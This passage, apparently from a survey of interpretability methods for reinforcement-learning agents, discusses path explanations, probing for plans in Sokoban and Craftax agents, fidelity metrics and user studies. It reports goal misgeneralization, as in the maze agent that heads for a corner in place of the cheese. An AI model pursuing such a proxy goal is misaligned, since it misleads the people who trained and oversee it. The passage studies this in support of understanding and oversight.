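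A person might easily leave out the last feature, the straight-line distance. The mouse can't walk through walls, so this distance is irrelevant to the best route once the number of steps is known. Yet it seemed to affect the agent's choice, as if the agent were drawn more to cheese that looked close. The evidence is modest, since dropping either distance from the decision square lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Mini and colleagues are more confident about the step count than about the straight line. Still, an investigator who picks only the features a sensible agent would need will miss any others the trained agent uses. Testing the compressed description on new mazes, as Mini and colleagues did, at least shows how much of the agent's behavior it fails to predict.

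### Small errors along a long path

The errors of a learned transition model accumulate along a path even when they are independent, and one error can also cause more. After one wrong step, the model makes its next prediction from an incorrect state. The policy picks an action for that state, and both the state and the action may be far from anything in the training data.

This problem is worse when the model predicts images. In a full-sized maze, the cheese fills one of 625 squares. A model that predicted the next image perfectly except for leaving out the cheese would get about 99.8% of the squares right, so its average error would be very low. But from then on, the policy would act as though the maze had no cheese, and the drawn path could lead to the wrong place.

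Investigators can limit prediction errors by restarting the prediction from a recorded state every few steps, or by stopping the path where the model becomes unreliable. To find that point, they can compare predictions with recorded runs at 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead and report the accuracy at each distance. They should measure how accurately the model predicts things the policy responds to, such as the cheese's location, as well as the average error per pixel.

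### One path that fits two goals

A path can be correct at every step and still not show which goal the agent is pursuing. If the cheese is in the top-right corner, an agent that seeks cheese and an agent that seeks the corner take the same route. *CoinRun* (2023) makes the general point for levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. In those levels, a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the right are equal, so the same policy is best for both.

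Bayes' rule shows why collecting more paths doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues use it to infer an agent's goal from a trajectory. For two candidate goals, it gives

P(corner | path) / P(cheese | path) = [ P(path | corner) / P(path | cheese) ] × [ P(corner) / P(cheese) ]

The last ratio is what the investigator believed beforehand. When the cheese is in the corner, a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker are equally likely to produce the path, so the middle ratio is 1 and even a thousand such paths wouldn't change the investigator's belief. Suppose instead that the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse takes a route to the corner that a corner-seeker would take 90% of the time and a cheese-seeker 5% of the time. That single path multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking the corner rather than the cheese by 18.

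The same ambiguity affects methods that build on paths. For example, an intention-aware graph built from such mazes would give "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" the same probability. The agent's values also cannot distinguish the two goals if the rewards always arrive together. The value-ambiguity theorem concerns a different problem, in which two routes have the same value. Here, the uncertainty is about which goal a known route serves.

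A sub-goal can cause the same confusion. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with keys and locked chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. These mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and a path explanation would rightly have marked the keys as sub-goals on the way to the chests. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

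### What happened when the cheese moved

When the cheese was always in the same corner during training, the mouse ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the cheese placed at varying spots within larger and larger blocks at the top right. The larger the block, the better the agents did with cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the block was quite large. The agent trained with the 5×5 block falls in between. It had a 71.4% success rate and in some mazes went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes it.

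In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested one agent from the same group on individual mazes. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. With cheese in the bottom left, it moved right with a probability of 69%. To test whether the corner might be a sub-goal that the agent visits before going to the cheese, they placed it in the corner with a direct path to the cheese on its left. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left with a probability of less than 10%. This counts against the sub-goal explanation, although one maze is weak evidence.

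Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They picked out 11 channels by eye because their activations peaked where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze, left the rest of the network alone and checked the most probable action at the decision square. They did this in 200 mazes:

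| Source of the replacement activations | Most probable action changed |
|---|---|
| maze with the cheese in a different place | 40% |
| maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% |

If the channels carried only the location of the cheese, the second figure would be zero. The gap between the two still shows that the location they carry affects what the agent does, which no path could have shown. The effect is weaker when averaged over all squares in 30 mazes. Replacements from a random maze shifted the action probabilities by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for replacements from mazes with the cheese in the same place. With 11 randomly chosen channels, both figures were around 0.6% or less. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are smaller than expected if their account of the channels were entirely accurate.

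Editing the activations could also redirect the mouse. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5 often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, chose a target square and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These are probabilities per step, so even at 0.695 the mouse would follow a 20-step route without deviating in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, although it could still arrive after pauses and detours. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

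Changing the training levels can prevent some of this ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level then found coins anywhere. Both remedies require training a new agent, so someone explaining an existing one can only vary the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the maze with cheese in the corner, defines a suitable edit that moves the cheese to a random square with a chosen probability and otherwise puts it in the corner. Comparing the agent's paths in both kinds of maze would show how much its route depends on the cheese.

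### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

We can know an agent's goal without knowing whether it has worked out the route in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the next state. It has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times (three "ticks") before every move.

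Bush and colleagues would call the agent's computation planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

To find plans, the researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Each probe saw only the 32 activations at its square's position. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw the board instead of the activations, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

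The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. The arrows changed as the agent computed. In one level, the agent replaced an obvious route for a box with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be impossible. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grew at once.

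To test whether the agent acted on these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route at the appropriate square. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates, in per cent, were:

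| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Each rate covers 200 levels, made from 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. The random directions worked surprisingly often in most rows, and their results varied widely between sets, so the comparison with them matters more than the raw percentages. The probe directions did better than the random ones in every row. Together with the changing arrows, this is strong evidence that the agent uses a plan.

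A path explanation of the same agent could match its plan and still misdescribe how the agent computed it. A rollout shows the route the agent finally takes but omits the one it considered and dropped. It also runs from start to finish, whereas the agent built parts of its plan backwards from the targets.

A plan can also change while the board stays the same. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. During training, the agent began to solve more levels when given this extra time at about the point when the probes could read its plans reliably. An explanation based only on the board would miss the effect of those five steps.

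Most of the evidence comes from one network design in one puzzle. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pacman, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Reflexes in an open-ended game

Bush's blog post *Searching for Goals* looked for something similar in a less restricted setting and didn't find it. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters. It had played a billion steps of Craftax, a Minecraft-like game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. If the agent kept an internal record of its current goal, such as collecting coal, changing that record might redirect it.

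Linear probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its candidate goals accurately, but so did probes trained on only the raw observation. In Craftax, what the agent sees and carries often makes the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The post concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, though the probes could only rule out goal information that a linear classifier can read.

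A second approach changed the network's weights. The investigators trained copies of the agent for 50 million more steps, each rewarded for one thing, such as killing cows. They then transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy. Each set of transplanted weights worked only for the goal it had been trained on, and there seemed to be no common mechanism that could direct the agent toward any chosen goal.

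The post interprets this as a set of goal-conditioned reflexes without redirectable long-horizon reasoning. On this view, certain situations trigger the agent's responses, and retraining strengthens some of those responses. The post calls the evidence on the weights inconclusive. If the interpretation is right, a path from wood through a pickaxe to coal could predict the agent's behavior very well even if the agent never represents coal while collecting wood, because each situation would trigger the response that leads to the next.

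### Predicting where a forager will go

The foraging study falls between these two cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded their agent's hidden state at every step and used ridge regression, a linear method, to predict the agent's later position from it. They fitted the predictor on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. It predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers regard this as evidence of implicit planning.

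The result depended on training the agent to report its current position relative to where it started, as well as to maximize reward. When the researchers removed this extra task, the predictor did no better than chance. Agents trained without it did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. An agent can therefore move in much the same way whether or not anyone can predict its future position from its hidden state.

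Even successful predictions of the agent's future position have a simpler explanation than a plan. If the agent's hidden state encodes its current position, and the agent regularly returns from the edge of the arena to the middle, a predictor could learn this habit and partly predict where the agent will go from its current position alone. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and the agent's route changed with it. The foraging evidence comes from prediction. A comparable test would edit the foraging agent's hidden state to represent a different destination and check whether the agent went there.

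In a later summary of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that behaviour alone reveals little about how an agent makes decisions. An agent heading for food could take the same path whether it is following a planned route, deciding from moment to moment on the basis of memory, or applying a simple rule.

### Language models trained without a critic

Some agents have no learned value function. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that its developers trained largely by reinforcement learning to solve problems through written reasoning. DeepSeek's 2025 report describes the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which drops the critic. Critics for language models are often as large as the policy, so leaving one out saves a great deal of memory and computation.

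The method samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. It then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer scores +1.73 and an incorrect one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every word in that answer gets the same score. Training therefore produces no estimate of how promising a half-finished answer was, so an investigator can't plot a value map or measure a value gap.

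One could estimate such values afterwards. If 60 of 100 continuations from a given point end in a correct answer, the estimated value there is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.05. But the agent never learned this number and doesn't use it, so the estimate can help forecast the outcome but can't explain the agent's strategy.

Methods such as rollouts and SSX need only a policy and its transitions, not a critic, but they would be hard to apply to a language model. Its state is all the text so far, and a long text almost never occurs twice, so there are no repeated visits to count. Someone would first have to group texts into states such as "has found the faulty line" or "is checking the answer". If the agent also uses outside tools, an investigator may not be able to return to an earlier point and try again, because some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone.

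Researchers have tested the main path methods on games, simulated factories and kitchens, control problems and recordings of driving. Kim and colleagues used a language model to relay users' questions to a controller for water tanks, not as the agent under study. These tests therefore don't show how well a path would explain a language-model agent. *Searching for Goals* suggests that such agents might be easier to redirect than the Craftax agent, since they may have learned about almost any goal from their training text, but it doesn't demonstrate this.

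## Testing path explanations against agents and with people

A path explanation can misdescribe the agent, or describe it correctly but be no use to the reader. Researchers therefore have to test its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the agent does or computes, and whether it helps people predict the agent, find its faults or choose between agents.

A complete printout of a policy has perfect fidelity, but few people could use a list of 32,768 states and actions to work out where an agent is going. An incorrect explanation, on the other hand, can help people predict what an agent will do. If a mouse is heading for a corner that has cheese in it, the explanation "the mouse heads for the cheese" helps people predict its route as long as the cheese stays there.

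### Measuring fidelity

An investigator can test an explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do n steps after each recorded state and counting the correct predictions. Each prediction uses only the starting state, because correcting it after every step would hide errors that build up.

The count is hard to interpret without a baseline and a ceiling. If an agent goes forward 90% of the time, someone who always guesses "forward" will be right 90% of the time. And in the running example, nobody can predict where an agent that takes the bridge will be two steps later more than 70% of the time, because it reaches G with probability 0.7 and the pit with probability 0.3. Comparing probabilities avoids this ceiling. A common measure is the total variation distance,

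½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|, summed over the states s

where p is the predicted probability of being in s after n steps and q is the observed frequency. An explanation that shows only the most probable path gives G a probability of 1, so its distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A graph with the right probabilities has a distance of 0.

A graph's predictions of actions and of states need separate tests. The graph that merged C and D correctly predicts that the agent goes forward from both, but it also gives the agent an even chance of finishing on its first step from C, which is impossible. Topin and Veloso predicted the agent's actions n steps ahead, so their results don't show how well their graphs predict states.

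An investigator can measure what share of the marked sub-goals the agent goes on to reach, and what share of the agent's actual sub-goals the explanation marks. Both measures are needed because an explanation could score well on the first by marking only the next square, or on the second by marking every state. Rollouts are enough for the first measure, but the second requires an independent list of the agent's sub-goals, which is rarely available outside simple tasks such as a room with a locked door.

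The "faithfulness" figures in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* measure how far a strategic state moves when the search covers more or fewer steps. They compare one explanation with another instead of with the agent, so a method that always marked the same irrelevant square would get a perfect score.

The remaining test is to change the environment. The investigator writes down what the original explanation implies will happen, moves the cheese or blocks the corridor, and then runs the agent. Recomputing the explanation after the change would not test the original one, because a new rollout would match the agent even if the original explanation was wrong about the agent's goal. The investigator should also report separately the cases where the agent's behaviour changed, because if most edits have no effect, an explanation that always implies "no change" will look accurate.

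### Rebuilding an agent from its policy graph

A policy graph records how often the agent took each action in each abstract state, so it can also control an agent. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) rebuilt cartpole agents from their policy graphs to check the explanations. They trained 105 deep Q-learning agents for different lengths of time, recorded 2,000 runs of each, and described the states with predicates such as "the pole is falling left". Each rebuilt agent finds the current state in the graph and takes the action that the original agent took most often there.

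At first, the rebuilt agents often dropped the pole or left the track. Climent and colleagues noticed that the original agents could keep the pole leaning but stable by moving the cart, a situation their ten predicates couldn't describe. They added two predicates for it, and the rebuilt agents performed well. (As printed, the new predicates apply only when the pole's angular velocity is exactly zero, so the code presumably allows some tolerance.) The researchers point out that people checking the explanations by eye might not have noticed the omission.

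They also tested agents that chose between two policies at random on every step. A run succeeded if the agent lasted 200 steps:

| Policy choosing each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| original | 78.65% |
| rebuilt from the graph | 78.16% |
| original or rebuilt, at random | 72.95% |
| original or random actions, at random | 5.54% |
| random actions | 0% |

The original and rebuilt agents perform almost equally well. Replacing half of the original's actions with the graph's reduced performance only slightly, while replacing half with random actions ruined it, so the graph captures much of what keeps the pole up.

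However, the scores don't show that the two agents use the same strategy. Suppose the northern and southern routes round a building are equally long. An original agent that always goes north and a copy that always goes south will get the same score, but every path drawn from the copy will be wrong about the original.

Climent and colleagues found signs of such differences in cartpole. They ran the agents from the same starting positions and compared how much each moved its cart, using a rank correlation that would be 1 if the two agents' runs came in the same order. The correlation was only 0.26 for cart movement, compared with 0.55 for the pole's speed and rotation, so the agents affected the pole in more similar ways than they moved the cart. The rebuilt agents also failed more often between about steps 25 and 50. They conclude that the graph roughly describes the general strategy but may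 not explain what happens in a particular run.

An agent rebuilt from the graph can outperform the original it is meant to copy. Copies of agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the originals never reached 80%. Climent and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph generalizes well. But it is also evidence against the graph's fidelity, because a faithful copy would reproduce the original's failures too.

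The running example shows how this can happen. An agent that takes the corridor with probability 0.9 and the bridge with probability 0.1 reaches the goal 97% of the time. A copy that always takes the most frequent action never uses the bridge, so it always reaches the goal. The copy scores higher than the original because it omits the 3% of trips that end in the pit, which a safety officer most needs to know about.

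*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) compares two kinds of graph-based copies of agents in the Overcooked kitchens. A greedy copy always takes the original agent's most frequent action, while a stochastic copy picks each action as often as the original did. The greedy copies consistently beat the originals in two of the five layouts. In another layout, the greedy copies couldn't function properly, while the stochastic copies scored almost as well as the originals. The researchers recommend the stochastic graph for explanations because it follows the original more consistently.

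They also measured the average log-likelihood of the original agent's recorded moves, which is higher when the graph gives more probability to the action and next state that occurred. This measure uses the graph's arrows, which path explanations depend on. Wrong arrows wouldn't lower a rebuilt agent's score, because the agent looks up only its next action and the environment supplies the next state.

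Log-likelihood favours graphs that describe states in less detail. Suppose a graph puts every state in a single node and gives six actions equal probability. The next node is always predicted correctly, so each recorded move has probability 1/6, or 0.17. A detailed graph might assign probability 0.5 to the correct action and 0.25 to the correct next node, a product of 0.125, which is lower than the useless single-node graph's. In the Overcooked experiments, the graphs with the fewest predicates had the best log-likelihood, although in the divided kitchen the copies needed information about their partner's position to score well. Log-likelihoods are therefore comparable only between graphs that describe states in the same way.

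The ten Overcooked predicates allow more than 37 million combinations, most of which never occur in the recordings. In a state missing from the graph, the copy uses a state that differs in one predicate, or acts at random if it can't find one. The stochastic copies reached unrecorded states more often than the greedy ones. An explanation for such a state is based either on behaviour in a similar state or on no data, and it should make clear which.

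### Asking people what an agent is trying to do

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* reports a user study in which people saw explanations of the two Pacman policies and guessed whether each described EAT or HUNT, or answered "unclear". Each person answered ten questions with strategic-state explanations and ten with Viper-D, a display of decision-tree rules that highlights where Pacman, the ghost and the pill might be under each rule. The researchers received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds, not necessarily in AI, and removed five as likely duplicates.

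The participants were right more often with the strategic states (paired test, p = 0.01). They marked fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25% of the Viper-D ones. They also rated the strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding, but these ratings measure preference and don't add to the evidence on accuracy.

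Some of the gap in accuracy may come from the "unclear" option. If the study scored "unclear" as wrong, participants who chose it could have guessed instead and been right about half the time, which would have added more than 12 points to Viper-D's accuracy and less than 3 to that of the strategic states. The two methods also display their explanations differently. A strategic-state explanation shows whole boards from the game, where a participant can see which food is missing, so people might have done as well with ordinary boards from the agent's path. The study did not include such boards as a control.

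### Choosing which moments to show

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) used this kind of control in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three deep Q-learning agents to play Atari Pacman. One learned from the normal score, one earned reward only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then made short videos of each agent from five moments in its recorded play. They chose the moments either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks moments with large value gaps and avoids near-duplicates. Half of the videos also had a green saliency map.

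They calculated the gap by subtracting the second-best action value from the best. They did not use the lowest value in a state because they had found that some agents hardly ever tried certain actions, so that value could be arbitrary.

The study recruited 134 people online and assigned each of them to one kind of video. After watching each agent, they picked up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy, gaining a point for each correct object and losing a point for each wrong one. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which of the two should play on their behalf. Before the analysis, the researchers removed five people from the first task and 11 from the second for apparently not watching the videos attentively. The average results were:

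| Moments shown | Object score | Satisfaction in the object task (1–5) | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.50 | 3.17 | 54% |
| random, with saliency | 0.73 | 3.12 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 3.63 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency | 2.55 | 3.52 | 71% |

People who saw random moments chose the right agent little more often than the 50% expected by chance. Selecting the moments improved the object score with or without saliency maps, but it significantly improved the choice of agent only without the maps. Adding maps produced no significant improvement in either task, and most participants didn't mention the maps when explaining their answers.

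The table also shows why satisfaction can't replace a test of understanding. When the researchers added saliency maps to random moments, the object score fell by half but satisfaction barely changed. They tested only whether the maps raised the score, not whether they lowered it. When choosing an agent, people who saw the selected moments without maps did better than those who saw random ones, but they weren't significantly more satisfied.

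The object score relies on an answer key that two of the researchers wrote beforehand, using what they knew about each agent's training. But an agent can learn to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, as in the misplaced cheese example, and a participant who noticed this would lose points. The comparison task avoids this problem because the agents' average scores in the recorded play determined the right answers.

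The videos also consist of separate clips, not routes to a goal. They show that the choice of moments matters, which is encouraging for methods that pick out sub-goals, but they don't show whether marking a path's sub-goals helps people understand it better.

The second of two user surveys in Towers's 2025 thesis comes closer to testing an explanation of the future. Its task is based on debugging, where someone has to work out what an unfamiliar agent is trying to do. A hundred people saw explanations of decisions by Ms Pacman agents and chose each agent's goal from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some explanations were videos of similar decisions from the agent's past, showing where such a decision can lead. Others were summaries of the agent's expected future rewards, written by a large language model. The rest were saliency maps or descriptions of the agent's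 best action.

Towers reports that people identified the goals significantly better with his explanations of the future than with the baselines. Participants in both surveys also preferred his explanations. The survey recorded accuracy and preference separately, and the accuracy result is the most direct evidence here that information about an agent's future helps people understand its goal. It doesn't show that people can predict the agent's route, since someone can know that Pacman is after a power pill without knowing which way it will go.

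Huber and colleagues describe earlier studies that showed people examples of an agent's behaviour and asked them to predict what it would do. People predicted better when the examples suited the way they generalized, but how they generalized seemed to vary with the setting. A path that helps one reader predict the next turn may therefore be less useful to another.

### Preference and trust

Two other studies relied mainly on participants' opinions. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their grid-world agent. Participants picked the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and later said which properties had guided their choices. They tended to favour explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy rather than a single action, and explanations that gave plenty of information.

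The researchers suggest that participants had the first preference because the best next action was usually obvious in such an easy grid. They call the survey a pilot and planned a larger study of how much people learn from the explanations. Participants didn't have to predict anything, so they could have preferred a pleasing explanation with a serious omission. For instance, a reader who doesn't know about the pit has no reason to mark down an explanation that omits it.

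The study in *Why?* compared PolicyExplainer, a visual tool, with text explanations. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both to examine a taxi agent. They saw answers to questions such as "Why not take this other action?" and told the administrator when they thought they understood. With PolicyExplainer, this took an average of 40 to 59 seconds, depending on the type of question. The average times for text are not a fair comparison, because several participants gave up on the text, which they found too long and hard to follow.

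All ten participants preferred the visual explanations and rated them much better on ease of understanding, mental effort and trust. The researchers didn't check whether participants had understood correctly. They could have done so with another agent, a robot that carries one box at a time although it has room for two, by asking participants to predict what it would do when it passed a second box. Instead, participants explored this agent freely and said the answers helped them make sense of it.

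PolicyExplainer answers questions using a decision tree that reproduces at least 99% of the policy's actions, a good result on one measure of fidelity. The researchers deliberately fitted the tree to every state they had, which is reasonable for the taxi because its states can all be listed. For an agent that recommends HIV drugs, however, they had reduced a continuous range of patient conditions to 568 important states, so the 99% figure doesn't cover every patient the agent might see.

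Three HIV and vaccine researchers also tried the tool over several weeks, with a visualization expert operating it for them. They found it clear, and one took the clusters on the map of states as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. Their comments are useful, but the study didn't include a faulty drug policy for them to catch.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent's performance justifies it. Huber and colleagues call trust appropriate when it matches what a system can do, so they asked people to choose between agents of different quality. A similar test of PolicyExplainer would include a good drug policy and a bad one. If the tool raised trust in both equally, it would make the bad policy more dangerous.

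### Experts, large agents and plausible mistakes

The participants in these studies were mostly students, people with technical backgrounds and online workers. In Huber and colleagues' study, 14 of the 134 participants said they did research related to AI. Towers includes results from one expert user, too few to show how experts in general would do. An engineer debugging an agent can run it again, inspect its values and check a suspicious path, so a short survey is weak evidence of how much an explanation would help her.

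The agents were also small by current standards, and most played games or moved around grids. A reader can take in a Pacman board at a glance and already knows that ghosts are dangerous. Explanations may be harder to follow for an agent that works for hours with software tools, because a single state could fill many pages and the reader may not know which outcomes are bad.

The studies of strategic states, PolicyExplainer and strategy summaries also did not deliberately show participants a plausible but wrong path. This matters because people can find a path convincing for reasons unrelated to its fidelity, such as a sensible order of sub-goals. An experiment could test for this using the running example. All participants would learn the layout, including the pit below the bridge, and that the agent takes the bridge. One group would see the agent's routes with their correct probabilities,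 another would see only the path from A through B to G, and a control group would see no path. Everyone would then estimate how many of the agent's next 100 trips will end in the pit, and rate how much they trust the agent.

The correct answer is about 30. If the group that saw only the successful path gave less accurate estimates than the control group, showing the path would have done harm. If that group also reported the most trust, a study that measured only trust would have ranked the harmful explanation first.
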